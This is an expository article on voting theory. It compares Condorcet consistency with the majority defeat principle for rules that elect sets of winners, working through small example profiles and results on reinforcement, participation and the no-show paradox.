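# Condorcet Consistency and Majority Defeat in Voting Rules That Choose a Set of Winners

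## Ballots, pairwise majorities and sets of winners

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. Much of it concerns elections in which each voter ranks the candidates from best to worst. With two candidates, the obvious rule is to elect whichever one more voters prefer. With three or more, one can still compare each pair of candidates by majority, but there may be no candidate who beats every other.

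Two axioms (conditions that theorists impose on voting rules) define what it means for a rule to respect pairwise majorities. Condorcet consistency requires that a candidate who beats every other candidate head to head be the only winner. Majority defeat requires that a candidate lose only if a majority prefers some other candidate to them. The two axioms differ because voters can split evenly on a pair of candidates and because a rule can return several winners at once.

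### Profiles, margins and cycles

Each voter's ballot ranks all the candidates, without ties. The ballot abc ranks a first, b second and c last. A profile is the list of all voters' ballots in one election.

The margin of x over y is the number of voters who rank x above y minus the number who rank y above x. If seven voters prefer x and four prefer y, the margin of x over y is 3 and the margin of y over x is −3. When the margin of x over y is positive, x beats y, written x → y. When it is zero, the two have a pairwise tie.

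The majority graph of a profile has a point for each candidate and an arrow from x to y whenever x beats y. The margin graph also labels each arrow with its margin. A majority path is a chain of candidates in which each beats the next, and a majority cycle is a majority path that returns to its start.

Three voters with the ballots abc, bca and cab are enough to produce a cycle. The first and third voters prefer a to b, the first and second prefer b to c, and the second and third prefer c to a. So a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one, although no voter's own ranking contains a cycle. Cycles can also include four or more candidates. The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Holliday and Pacuit (2021), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, call them perhaps the main theoretical obstacle to rational democratic decisions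 among more than two candidates.

### Odd and even electorates

Suppose n people vote and k of them rank y above x. The other n − k rank x above y, so the margin of x over y is n − 2k. Since 2k is even, every margin in a profile has the same parity as the number of voters.

With an odd number of voters, no margin can be zero, so every pair has a winner. The majority graph is then a tournament, like the results of a round-robin competition without draws. In a tournament, a candidate is unbeaten exactly when it beats all the others, so there is at most one unbeaten candidate.

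With an even number of voters, a candidate can be unbeaten without beating every rival. An unbeaten candidate (many authors say "weak Condorcet winner") may tie with some or all rivals, and there may be several unbeaten candidates at once. An axiom that protects every unbeaten candidate covers those who tie, but an axiom that protects only a candidate who beats everyone does not. Most of the tension between Condorcet consistency and majority defeat comes from this difference.

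The parity argument holds only if ballots are strict and complete. If ballots allow equal rankings, even an odd number of voters can produce ties. For example, a single voter who ranks a and b equally, both above c, produces a margin of 0 between a and b and a margin of 1 for each of them over c.

The practical importance of ties depends heavily on the size of the electorate. Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025), in *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*, counted the elections without a Condorcet winner (a candidate who beats every other) in four databases. In one, with an average of about nine voters per election, 205 of 974 elections had none. In the records of an online polling service, with an average of about 27 voters, 6,050 of 22,477 had none. Only one of 364 political elections averaging some 45,000 voters had no Condorcet winner, as did two of 458 elections in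 another collection, which averaged about 75,000 voters. These counts do not separate ties from cycles. Still, a committee of a dozen will split evenly between two candidates far more often than a city will, and ties have little practical importance in a mayoral race.

### Three worked profiles

Three small elections are enough to separate most of the ideas in this area.

| | Ballots | Who beats whom | Pairwise ties |
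|---|---|---|---|
| Profile 1 (2 voters) | abc, bca | b → c by 2 | a with b, a with c |
| Profile 2 (9 voters) | 3 abcd, 2 bcad, 1 dbca, 3 dcab | a → b, b → c, c → a, each by 3; a, b and c → d, each by 1 | none |
| Profile 3 (6 voters) | 2 cdab, 2 adbc, 1 bacd, 1 bcda | a → b, b → c, c → d, d → b, each by 2 | a with c, a with d |

In Profile 1, both voters rank b above c, so b beats c by a margin of 2. One voter ranks a first and the other ranks a last, so a ties with both b and c. Candidates a and b are therefore unbeaten, but neither beats every other candidate.

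In Profile 2 the number of voters is odd, so every pair has a winner. The three abcd voters and the three dcab voters rank a above b, and the remaining three rank b above a, so a beats b by six votes to three, a margin of 3. Everyone except the dcab voters ranks b above c, and everyone except the abcd voters ranks c above a, so these contests are also six to three. These three majorities form Condorcet's cycle again, with larger numbers. Candidate d has the most first places, with four, but the other five voters rank d last, so d loses to each of the others by five votes to four, and no candidate is unbeaten.

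In Profile 3, a is the only unbeaten candidate, but a beats only b. The four cdab and adbc voters rank a above b, and the other two rank b above a. The two adbc voters and the bacd voter prefer a to both c and d, and the other three voters prefer both c and d to a, so a ties with c and with d. The other three candidates form a cycle in which b beats c, c beats d and d beats b, each by four votes to two.

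### Why a rule returns a set

A voting correspondence is a rule F that assigns every profile a nonempty set of winners. If the set contains more than one candidate, a tiebreak follows. The definition does not specify the tiebreak, which could be a lottery or a runoff with a partly different group of voters, as Holliday and Pacuit (2021) suggest in *Split Cycle*. For the two axioms, "winning" therefore means being in the set before any tiebreak, so a candidate in the set who loses the tiebreak still counts as a winner.

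Two fairness conditions, anonymity and neutrality, prevent a voting rule from always choosing exactly one winner. Anonymity requires that the outcome stay the same when voters trade ballots. Neutrality requires that when candidates trade names on every ballot, the winners trade names in the same way. Holliday, Norman and colleagues (2022) go through the standard argument in *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting*. If there are two candidates, and half the voters rank x above y while half rank y above x, then swapping the two names gives the same collection of ballots, cast by different voters. Anonymity keeps the outcome fixed while neutrality swaps x and y in it, so x wins if and only if y does. Since at least one candidate must win, both do.

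The same argument applies to Condorcet's cycle, which has no pairwise tie. Renaming a as b, b as c and c as a turns the ballots abc, bca, cab into bca, cab, abc, which are the same three ballots. So if a rule treats all voters equally and all candidates equally, and any candidate wins, all three win. A rule could avoid this by favouring the chair's ballot or the alphabetically first candidate, but that is a built-in tiebreak that treats voters or candidates unequally.

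Anonymity and neutrality do not determine how large the winning set should be when the symmetry between candidates is broken. A rule that always returns every candidate satisfies both conditions but is useless for choosing among them.

### Winners and defeats

Some rules give a defeat relation for each profile, not just a set of winners. This relation specifies which candidates defeat which others, and its only restriction is that two candidates cannot defeat each other. The winners are the candidates whom no candidate defeats.

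Whether x beats y depends only on the ballots, but whether x defeats y also depends on the voting rule. For example, plurality voting, which elects whoever has the most first places, can be read as a defeat relation in which x defeats y when x has more first places than y. In Profile 2, d has four first places, a has three, b has two and c has none. So d defeats the other three under plurality, although each of them beats d.

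The simplest way to relate defeat to pairwise majorities is to let x defeat y exactly when x beats y. In Condorcet's cycle this leaves no winner, since each candidate is defeated by another. An acyclic relation, meaning one without cycles, always leaves at least one candidate undefeated when the set of candidates is finite. If every candidate were defeated, we could start with any candidate, move to one who defeats them, then to one who defeats the second, and continue indefinitely. Because there are only finitely many candidates, one would eventually appear twice. The sequence from the first appearance to the second, read backwards, would be a cycle of defeats, which contradicts the assumption that the relation is acyclic.

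Acyclicity is sufficient, but not necessary, for some candidate to be undefeated. In Profile 3, if "defeats" simply means "beats", then b, c and d defeat one another in a cycle, while a is undefeated and wins. Holliday and Pacuit separate the two requirements because requiring an undefeated candidate in every profile is strictly weaker than ruling out cycles. Both are much weaker than Kenneth Arrow's requirement that a social welfare function return a full ranking of the candidates, with ties allowed.

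Any voting correspondence can be represented by a defeat relation in which every winner defeats every loser and there are no other defeats. This relation is acyclic, and its undefeated candidates are exactly the winners. But different defeat relations can produce the same winning set. In Profile 1, for example, the winning set is {a, b} if only b defeats c, and also if both a and b defeat c. A majority backs b's defeat of c, since b beats c by 2, but no majority backs a's defeat of c, since a and c are tied. An axiom about defeats can therefore impose a requirement that cannot be stated as an axiom about winning sets.

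### From a graph back to ballots

Examples are easier to read as graphs than as lists of ballots, but a graph is a valid example only if some set of ballots produces it. Debord (1987) showed in *Caractérisation des matrices des préférences nettes et méthodes d'agrégation associées* when this is possible. If each ordered pair of distinct candidates is assigned an integer m(x, y), with m(y, x) = −m(x, y), then some set of ballots has exactly these margins if and only if the integers are all even or all odd. A missing arrow means a margin of zero, which is even, so a graph with any missing arrow must have only even margins.

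The parity calculation above shows that the condition is necessary. Its sufficiency follows from adding voters in pairs. With four candidates x, y, z and w, add one voter with the ballot xyzw and one with the ballot wzxy. Both rank x above y, which adds 2 to the margin of x over y. No other margin changes, because the first ballot ranks x and y above z and w, and z above w, while the second reverses each of these comparisons. With more candidates, the first ballot lists x, y and then the rest in some order, and the second lists the rest in reverse order and then x, y. Ding and colleagues call this a McGarvey pair, after David McGarvey, who showed in 1953 that every pattern of arrows and ties is the majority graph of some profile.

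One can build a graph with even margins by adding, for each arrow, half as many of these pairs as its margin. A margin of 6 takes three pairs, or six voters. If every margin is zero, one ballot and its exact reverse are enough. For odd margins, Holliday and colleagues begin with a single ballot. Its margins are all 1 or −1, so subtracting them from the target margins leaves even numbers, which the pairs can produce.

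The construction of Profile 2 starts with one ballot, abcd, which gives a, b and c their margins of 1 over d. The margins still to be added are 2 for a over b, 2 for b over c, and 4 for c over a. The last is larger because the first ballot ranks a above c. These margins require one, one and two pairs of ballots respectively, which together with the first ballot make nine voters: 2 abcd, 1 dcab, 1 bcad, 1 dabc, 2 cabd and 2 dbca.

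These ballots give the same margins as Profile 2, but two voters rank c first here and nobody does in Profile 2. The method also sometimes uses more voters than necessary. For Profile 3 it needs four pairs of voters, eight in all, when six voters are enough. McGarvey's original proof used m(m − 1) voters for m candidates, and *What majority decisions are possible* credits Erdős and Moser with reducing the number to the order of m/log m.

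Many voting rules are margin-based, meaning that any two profiles with the same margins produce the same outcome. For these rules, the margin graph contains all the information needed to determine the outcome. Plurality and instant runoff, which eliminates the candidates with the fewest first places round by round, are not margin-based, so testing them requires the ballots themselves.

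## Condorcet consistency and its different wordings

A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate, and no profile has more than one. If x and y were both Condorcet winners, the margins of x over y and of y over x would both be positive, which is impossible because each is the negative of the other. Many profiles have no Condorcet winner, including Profiles 1, 2 and 3.

Condorcet consistency requires that F(P) = {x}, so that x is the only winner, whenever x is the Condorcet winner in the profile P. If P has no Condorcet winner, the axiom allows any nonempty set of winners. A rule can therefore satisfy it by electing the Condorcet winner if there is one and every candidate otherwise. Brandt and Lederer (2021), in *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness*, call this the Condorcet rule.

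### Weaker and stronger versions

A weaker version requires only that the Condorcet winner be among the winners, possibly alongside others. Even a rule that always elects everyone satisfies it. This version follows from a principle that Holliday and Pacuit call stability for winners: if x would win without y, and x beats y, then x still wins after y joins. A Condorcet winner x would win by default as the only candidate, and because x beats each of the others, x remains a winner as they join one at a time. The principle doesn't require the newcomers to lose, so it does not imply the full axiom.

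Brandt and Lederer use a stronger version, under which F returns a single winner if and only if that candidate is the Condorcet winner. Without a Condorcet winner, at least two candidates must win, so a rule cannot use the sizes of the majorities to pick one winner from a cycle. Suppose a beats b by 1, b beats c by 3 and c beats a by 5. Many rules violate this version by electing b alone, because b's only loss is the narrowest. Brandt and Lederer derive this version for margin-based rules from a few mild conditions and a requirement that no voter gain by misreporting a ranking.

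Two other versions concern unbeaten candidates. One requires every unbeaten candidate to win, which is the same as the choice form of majority defeat. The other requires that only unbeaten candidates win if there are any. Barberà and Bossert (2023), in *Intermediate Condorcet Winners and Losers*, call the latter "weak Condorcet winner consistency" and ordinary Condorcet consistency "strong". "Weak" and "strong" describe the candidates, and the axiom about weak winners is the more demanding of the two. It implies Condorcet consistency, because a candidate who beats everyone is the only unbeaten candidate and F(P) cannot be empty. Requiring every unbeaten candidate to win implies only that a Condorcet winner is among the winners, since a rule that elects everyone also satisfies this requirement.

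In *Weak Condorcet winner(s) revisited*, Felsenthal and Tideman (2014) instead define a weak Condorcet winner as an unbeaten candidate who is not a strong Condorcet winner, so a profile with a Condorcet winner has no weak one. They also report confusion in the literature about which rules respect both kinds of winner. For the older proposals, Barberà and Bossert cite two works by Peter Fishburn, from 1973 and 1977.

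Barberà and Bossert object to the weak notion. If one voter ranks x above y and another ranks y above x, the two candidates tie. Each is then a weak Condorcet winner, because it is unbeaten, and also a weak Condorcet loser, because it beats nobody. They propose an intermediate Condorcet winner, who is unbeaten and beats at least one rival. Their consistency condition allows only such candidates to win when there are any. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, call a rule that elects all of them and nobody else a "strong Condorcet extension". "Strong" thus has at least three meanings in this literature, and only each paper's definitions show which one applies.

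In Profile 1 (abc, bca), b beats c and a ties with both. The versions allow very different outcomes there.

| Requirement | Winning sets allowed in Profile 1 |
|---|---|
| A Condorcet winner wins alone (Condorcet consistency) | any nonempty set |
| A Condorcet winner is among the winners | any nonempty set |
| One candidate wins alone if and only if that candidate is the Condorcet winner | {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c}, {a, b, c} |
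| Every unbeaten candidate wins | {a, b}, {a, b, c} |
| Only unbeaten candidates win, if there are any | {a}, {b}, {a, b} |
| Only intermediate Condorcet winners win, if there are any | {b} |

Condorcet consistency allows c to win alone, even though both voters prefer b to c. If the winners must be exactly the unbeaten candidates, the winning set is {a, b}. The intermediate version excludes a, so no rule can satisfy it and also elect every unbeaten candidate. The disagreement is about whether b's victory over c gives b a better claim than a when a and b tie.

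Profile 3 produces another conflict. Its only unbeaten candidate is a, who ties with c and d. If only unbeaten candidates may win, a must win alone. The "if and only if" version forbids this, because a is not a Condorcet winner. Both versions strengthen Condorcet consistency, but no rule for four candidates satisfies both.

With an odd number of voters and strict ballots, no pair can tie, so the wordings differ less. Allowing only unbeaten candidates to win is then the same as Condorcet consistency. Requiring every unbeaten candidate to win means only that a Condorcet winner must be among the winners. The "if and only if" version is still stronger, since it requires at least two winners from every cycle.

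### The Condorcet loser criterion

A Condorcet loser is a candidate whom every other candidate beats, such as d in Profile 2. The Condorcet loser criterion requires that a Condorcet loser never win.

Condorcet consistency excludes the Condorcet loser only when the profile has a Condorcet winner. Minimax (also called maximin), which elects the candidates whose worst loss is smallest, is Condorcet consistent. In Profile 2 it elects d, who never loses by more than 1, while a, b and c each lose once by 3. Instant runoff never elects a Condorcet loser, who would lose the final two-candidate round, but it can eliminate a Condorcet winner early, so it is not Condorcet consistent.

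One cannot strengthen the loser criterion as one can Condorcet consistency. In a two-voter election with opposite rankings, a ban on every candidate who beats nobody would exclude all the candidates, but a voting correspondence must elect someone.

### Why elect the Condorcet winner

The main argument for the axiom is that a majority could overturn a result that violates it. If x is the Condorcet winner and the rule elects y, more than half the voters prefer x to y, so a coordinated majority could overthrow y, as Brandt and colleagues put it. If x wins, no majority can agree on a replacement.

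Holliday and Pacuit discuss a simplified version of the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, with a Republican r, a Democrat d and a Progressive p. Of every 100 voters, 37 rank the candidates rdp, 29 dpr and 34 pdr. The Democrat beats the Republican by 63 to 37 and the Progressive by 66 to 34. But the Democrat has the fewest first-place votes, so instant runoff eliminates d and elects p. The 66 voters who prefer d to p, most of whom rank the Republican first, share an objection to this result that electing d would resolve.

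A Condorcet winner x should win alone, because if x and y both win, a tiebreak can elect y even though a majority prefers x to y. A Condorcet winner also remains one when other candidates withdraw, because each pairwise contest depends only on how voters rank the two candidates in it.

The argument does not help in a cycle, because whichever candidate wins, a majority could overthrow them. When there are pairwise ties, it supports more than Condorcet consistency requires. In Profile 1, both voters would replace c with b, but no majority would replace a or b, which gives a reason to exclude c but not to choose between a and b. The argument also depends only on how many voters prefer one candidate to another. Someone who thinks a mayor needs a large base of first-choice support could accept every number in the Burlington example and still object to electing the Democrat.

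Barberà and Bossert describe Condorcet consistency as "in essence, universally accepted". Its best-known difficulties arise when two electorates merge or new voters join.

### Merging two electorates

Reinforcement is an axiom which says that if two separate groups vote on the same candidates and have at least one winner in common, the merged group must elect exactly the common winners. In symbols, F(P + P′) = F(P) ∩ F(P′) whenever the intersection is not empty. If two districts would each elect b, it seems strange for them to reject b when they vote together.

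H. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick showed in 1978 that reinforcement conflicts with respecting pairwise majorities. They stated their theorem for weak Condorcet winners and only briefly mentioned the variant for ordinary Condorcet consistency. Nine voters are enough to construct an example of the conflict.

| Group | Ballots | Margin of a over b | Margin of b over c | Margin of a over c | Winners |
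|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 abc, 2 bca, 2 cab | 2 | 2 | −2 | {a, b, c} |
| Second | 2 bac, 1 acb | −1 | 1 | 3 | {b} |
| Merged | all nine | 1 | 3 | 1 | {a} |

The first group is Condorcet's cycle with every ballot doubled, so a rule that treats all voters equally and all candidates equally elects all three candidates. In the second group, b is the Condorcet winner, so a Condorcet-consistent rule elects b alone. Since b is the only winner common to both groups, reinforcement requires the merged group to elect b alone. But a beats both b and c by five votes to four in the merged group, so Condorcet consistency requires it to elect a alone.

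The conflict arises even without equal treatment, because any rule must choose at least one winner for the first group. If b is not one of those winners, one can rename the candidates in the second group so that its Condorcet winner is one of them. Brandt and colleagues also point out that the example needs only the half of reinforcement that requires common winners to keep winning.

In a 2022 lecture, the economist Hervé Moulin asked for the smallest number of voters at which Condorcet consistency and reinforcement conflict when there are three candidates. An argument based on Young and Levenglick's work used 13 voters. A computer search found that eight are enough, although no human-readable proof of this is known without assuming anonymity. With seven or fewer voters, the two properties are compatible. One rule that satisfies both breaks minimax ties with a points system that favours some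 candidates over others.

If a rule must treat voters and candidates equally, Condorcet consistency and reinforcement already conflict with five voters. Two of them vote abc and bac. If c won among these two, reinforcement would make c the only winner once a voter with the ballot cab joined, but a would be the Condorcet winner of that three-voter election. So c loses, and by symmetry a and b both win. The other three voters form Condorcet's cycle, abc, bca and cab, which by symmetry elects all three candidates. Reinforcement therefore requires the merged group to elect both a and b, but a beats each rival by three votes to two, so Condorcet consistency requires a to win alone.

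These five ballots also show how much reinforcement restricts the choice of voting rule. A scoring rule gives each candidate a fixed number of points for each position on a ballot and elects the candidates with the most points. Young proved in 1975 that scoring rules are the only anonymous and neutral rules that satisfy both reinforcement and continuity, a condition that lets a large enough group outweigh a small one. Among the five voters, a and b each have two first places, two second places and one last place, so every scoring rule gives them equal points and none can elect a alone.

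Holliday and Pacuit reply that a rule that has all nine ballots in the earlier example should not have to follow the result it would give with only six or three of them. In the first group, fairness requires a three-way tie even though a beats b by 2, so the tie does not show that a and b have equal support against each other. The three voters in the second group all prefer a to c, which removes a's only loss, and they reduce a's lead over b without eliminating it. For the same reason, one cannot simply delete a symmetrical cycle from a profile as if its ballots cancelled out.

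This explains the change of winner well if ballots express preferences that the group has to reconcile, but it is less convincing if ballots are independent, error-prone judgments about a true ranking. Holliday and Pacuit acknowledge that in the second case, any rule justifiable as a maximum likelihood estimator satisfies reinforcement. No Condorcet-consistent rule can therefore have that justification.

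### Adding new voters

Participation requires that no voter get a better result by staying home. Under a rule that always elects one candidate, adding a voter must either leave the winner unchanged or elect someone the new voter prefers. Fishburn and Steven Brams found in 1983 that the single transferable vote, whose one-winner form is instant runoff, violates this requirement, and they called the violation the no-show paradox. Instant runoff is not Condorcet-consistent, so the problem is not unique to Condorcet-consistent rules.

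Positive involvement is a more limited requirement. If x is a winner and a new voter who ranks x first joins, x must remain a winner. Holliday and Pacuit illustrate a failure with an example adapted from Moulin, in which a faces b and the winner then faces c. With ballots such as 2 abc, 2 bca and 1 cab, a beats b by three votes to two and then loses to c by the same score, so c wins. If two voters with the ballot cba join, b beats a and then c, each by four votes to three, so adding two voters who rank c first makes c lose.

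In the seven-voter election, b is the Condorcet winner, so any Condorcet-consistent rule that elects c from the original five ballots violates positive involvement. This is an instance of a general principle that Brandt and colleagues trace to Joaquín Pérez and Moulin. If y beats x by a margin of m, and any candidate who beats y does so by a smaller margin, then a Condorcet-consistent rule with positive involvement cannot elect x.

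To prove this, suppose x wins and add m − 1 voters who rank x first and y second. By positive involvement, x still wins. But y now beats x by 1. Since all margins in a profile have the same parity, any candidate who beat y before did so by at most m − 2. The new ballots add m − 1 to y's margin over every candidate except x, so y now beats them all. This makes y the Condorcet winner, so x cannot win, which is a contradiction.

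The same principle gives a proof of Moulin's 1988 theorem that no rule that always elects one candidate can satisfy both Condorcet consistency and participation when there are at least four candidates and 25 voters. For such a rule, participation implies positive involvement. The proof uses 15 voters with the ballots 3 adbc, 3 adcb, 5 dbca and 4 bcad, and then adds four voters with the ballot cabd.

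| Contest | 15 voters | 19 voters |
|---|---|---|
| a against d | a by 5 | a by 9 |
| b against c | b by 9 | b by 5 |
| c against a | c by 3 | c by 7 |
| d against b | d by 7 | d by 3 |
| d against c | d by 7 | d by 3 |
| b against a | b by 3 | a by 1 |

In the 15-voter election, d beats b and c by 7, and only a beats d, by 5, so neither b nor c can win. Nobody beats a by more than 3, so d cannot win either, and a is the only winner.

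The four new voters prefer only c to a, so participation requires the winner among 19 voters to be a or c. But c now beats a by 7 and loses to no candidate by more than 5, which rules out a. And b beats c by 5 and loses to no candidate by more than 3, which rules out c and leaves no possible winner. The largest election in the proof has 25 voters, because ruling out a requires adding six voters to these 19. If there are more than four candidates, the extra ones can be placed at the bottom of every ballot, where they cannot win.

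In *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016) found the exact number of voters at which the conflict begins. They used a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a list of logical conditions can all hold at once. With four candidates there are 24 possible ballots, and a direct encoding for seven voters would need more than 400 billion variables. They therefore began with margin-based rules, which have far fewer cases, and used the resulting proofs to find a general proof.

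With four candidates, Condorcet consistency and participation first conflict at 12 voters. For up to 11 voters, the solver constructed a Condorcet-consistent rule that satisfies participation, and its choices are compatible with minimax in 99.8% of cases. The conflict requires at least four candidates, because Moulin had shown that minimax with a fixed tie-breaking order satisfies participation with three. A committee of up to 11 people choosing among four options can therefore avoid the paradox, though it may need an unusual rule.

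Holliday and Pacuit accept positive involvement but think participation is too strong a requirement. A voter with the ballot cbda prefers b to d, but the ballot also helps c against b and d against a. If c is the main threat to b, and a is the main threat to d, the ballot can weaken b and strengthen d against their main threats. The margins below follow the pattern of their example. By Debord's theorem, some set of ballots produces the margins in the first column.

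| Contest | Before | After one cbda ballot | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| b against a | b by 5 | b by 6 | b by 7 |
| d against c | d by 7 | d by 6 | d by 5 |
| c against b | c by 3 | c by 4 | c by 5 |
| a against d | a by 5 | a by 4 | a by 3 |
| a against c | a by 1 | tie | c by 1 |
| d against b | d by 1 | tie | b by 1 |

At the start, b beats a by 5 and loses to c by 3 and to d by 1. After two voters join, d beats c by 5 and loses to a by 3 and to b by 1. Exchanging a with c and b with d turns the first set of margins into the second. A neutral, margin-based rule that elects b alone at the start must therefore elect d alone at the end, even though both new voters prefer b to d.

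The example is persuasive only if b should win at the start. Minimax elects b, whose worst loss is the smallest. The Borda rule, which adds up each candidate's margins, elects d at the start and b at the end, a change the new voters welcome. So the example shows why someone who already favours a rule like minimax can tolerate failures of participation, but it gives a supporter of Borda little reason to tolerate them. Holliday and Pacuit also argue that every reasonable rule rewards some strategic behaviour, and that an incentive to abstain is therefore not decisive.

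The middle column shows how set-valued rules can avoid one form of the paradox. After one new ballot, exchanging a with c and b with d leaves the margins unchanged, so b and d must either both win or both lose. Split Cycle, which Holliday and Pacuit propose, elects b alone, then b and d together, then d alone. A rule that always elects one candidate cannot pass through such a tie. Because of the tie, neither new ballot replaces a sole winner with another sole winner whom the voter likes less. Holliday and Pacuit prove that a single new ballot never does this under Split Cycle.

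The conflict returns if voters compare whole sets of winners. An optimistic voter judges a set by its best member, and a pessimistic voter judges it by its worst. In the example, the second voter is worse off under the optimistic comparison and the first under the pessimistic one. Brandt and colleagues found that, with four or more candidates, no Condorcet-consistent rule satisfies optimistic participation when there are at least 17 voters, or pessimistic participation when there are at least 14. Both bounds are exact. The earlier theorem about pessimistic voters required an additional axiom, five candidates and 971 voters. If voters can leave some pairs of sets uncompared, Condorcet consistency and participation can again be compatible.

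Pérez studied a different set-valued condition in 2001. If x is a winner and a voter who prefers x to y then joins, y may win afterwards only if x still does. No Condorcet-consistent rule satisfies this condition either, but Holliday and Pacuit question whether any rule should. Suppose a voter with the ballot zxyw joins and the winners change from {x, w} to {z, y}. The condition forbids this change because y now wins without x. Yet the voter seems better off, since the winners are now their first and third choices instead of their second and last.

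Positive involvement avoids this difficulty because it concerns only the new voter's favourite. It is also compatible with Condorcet consistency, since minimax and Split Cycle satisfy both, though many other Condorcet-consistent rules fail it. Together the two axioms restrict the outcome in Profile 1, where Condorcet consistency alone allows any outcome. Adding a third voter with the ballot cba would make b the Condorcet winner, so c cannot win with only the original two voters. More generally, no rule that satisfies both axioms can elect a candidate whom an unbeaten candidate beats.

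But the two axioms do not guarantee that every unbeaten candidate wins. Leximin refines minimax by breaking ties by the candidates' second-worst margins, and then by their third-worst if necessary. In their study of three-candidate elections, Brandt and colleagues show that leximin satisfies both axioms in that setting. In Profile 1, a and b both have a worst margin of 0, the best of any candidate, but b's other margin is 2 and a's is 0. Leximin therefore elects b alone, and a loses although no majority prefers another candidate to a.

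## Majority defeat: no one loses without being beaten

In the simplified Burlington election, instant runoff eliminates the Democrat d and elects the Progressive p, who beats the Republican r by 63 votes to 37. Since d beats r by the same score, most voters preferred each of the other two candidates to r. But d also loses the election, even though neither p nor r beats d head-to-head.

This outcome violates a principle that Holliday and Pacuit call Majority Defeat. It requires that every losing candidate be defeated by some other candidate, and it allows x to defeat y only if a majority prefers x to y. The principle applies only when an election's result depends only on its own ballots, so it does not cover systems that carry over votes or outcomes from earlier elections.

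Each requirement is weak on its own. Instant runoff meets the first if "p defeats d" just means that p survived more rounds of the count. A rule meets the second if it counts nothing as a defeat and picks its winners some other way.

### A condition on winners and a condition on defeats

A defeat relation satisfies the relation form of majority defeat if x defeats y only when x beats y. A voting correspondence F satisfies the choice form if, in every profile P, each candidate outside F(P) is beaten by some other candidate.

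If a defeat relation satisfies the relation form, its winners satisfy the choice form. The winners are the undefeated candidates, so every loser is defeated by some candidate, who by the relation form also beats them. Conversely, suppose F satisfies the choice form, and let x defeat y whenever y loses and x beats y. Then every loser is defeated and no winner is, so the undefeated candidates are exactly F(P). The choice form therefore holds exactly when some defeat relation satisfying the relation form produces F's winners, although that relation may contain cycles.

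A rule's winners can satisfy the choice form even when its usual defeat relation violates the relation form. A March 2016 poll that Holliday and Pacuit discuss shows how this could happen. Donald Trump had the most first choices among the Republican candidates, 30%, but 57% of respondents preferred Ted Cruz to Trump, 57% preferred John Kasich and 56% preferred Marco Rubio. If plurality voting makes Trump defeat all three, each of these defeats violates the relation form. The choice form is harder to judge, because the poll did not include comparisons among Cruz, Kasich and Rubio. It holds if those three formed a majority cycle, since each was then beaten by one of the others. Otherwise, at least one of them lost without being beaten.

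### A minimum for the winning set

The choice form holds exactly when F(P) contains every unbeaten candidate. Suppose the choice form holds and x is unbeaten. If x lost, some candidate would beat x, so x must win. Conversely, if every unbeaten candidate wins, then every loser is beaten by some candidate.

The choice form requires every unbeaten candidate to win, and adding winners never violates it. If u of the m candidates are unbeaten and u is at least 1, the form allows 2^(m−u) winning sets, since each of the other candidates may win or lose. If every candidate is beaten, it allows any nonempty set.

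Condorcet consistency, by contrast, limits who can win. It excludes everyone except the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise requires nothing.

| Election | Unbeaten candidates | Winning sets the choice form allows | Winning sets Condorcet consistency allows | Sets both allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burlington | d | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Profile 1 | a, b | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Profile 2 | none | 15 | 15 | 15 |
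| Profile 3 | a | 8 | 15 | 8 |

This is why majority defeat does not imply Condorcet consistency, as Holliday and Pacuit point out. In Burlington, majority defeat guarantees that d is among the winners, but it also allows the winning set to be {d, p}, {d, r} or all three candidates. A tiebreak could then give the office to p.

The relation form leaves the same gap, because it restricts which defeats are allowed but never requires one. Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2022), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle*, supply such a requirement with Coherent Defeat, under which x defeats y whenever x beats y and no majority cycle contains both. No cycle can contain a Condorcet winner, because no candidate beats one. Coherent Defeat therefore makes a Condorcet winner defeat every other candidate, and since two candidates cannot defeat each other, the Condorcet winner is the only undefeated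 candidate.

When a profile has no majority cycles, Coherent Defeat and the relation form together imply that one candidate defeats another exactly when it beats that candidate. The winners are then exactly the unbeaten candidates. In Profile 1, the winning set is {a, b}.

### How ties separate the two axioms

Without pairwise ties, Condorcet consistency implies the choice form, because an unbeaten candidate then beats every rival and must win as the Condorcet winner.

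This argument can fail only if an unbeaten candidate ties with another candidate. If b and c tie but a beats both, a is still the Condorcet winner and the implication holds.

The implication can fail when there are ties. In Profile 1 (abc, bca), Condorcet consistency allows b to win alone although nobody beats a. Leximin elects b alone there, as do Copeland's rule, which subtracts pairwise losses from pairwise wins, and Black's rule, which uses Borda scores when there is no Condorcet winner.

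The two voters split evenly between a and b. There is a reasonable case for b, since both voters rank it first or second while one ranks a last, but that case depends entirely on how a and b each compare with c.

Holliday and Pacuit's view of tiebreaks narrows this disagreement. They allow a deterministic procedure to narrow the undefeated candidates further before any lottery, and they say this procedure need not establish new defeats. Someone who accepts majority defeat can therefore use b's win over c to choose b in the end, but cannot treat a as defeated. The difference may not matter to a committee that only needs a single winner. It matters more if the undefeated candidates go to a runoff in which other people may vote, because a would be on that ballot.

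### Deriving the principle from simpler axioms

Holliday and Pacuit derive majority defeat from axioms that never mention majorities, which addresses the objection that someone who doubts majority rule may raise, that the principle only restates it. They start with elections between two candidates and apply three conditions to the defeat relation. Anonymity and neutrality work as they do for winning sets. Monotonicity means that if x defeats y, then x still defeats y after a voter moves x from below y to above y.

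Suppose x defeats y when h voters prefer x and k voters prefer y. If h = k, the symmetry argument for an evenly split electorate applies to defeats too, so y would also have to defeat x. Since two candidates cannot defeat each other, h and k must differ.

Suppose h is smaller than k. If k − h of the voters who prefer y switch to x, then x has k supporters and y has h, and x still defeats y by monotonicity. But swapping the candidates' names in the original election produces the same counts, and y then defeats x by neutrality and anonymity. This is again a contradiction, so h must be larger than k. Therefore, in a two-candidate election, x defeats y only if x beats y.

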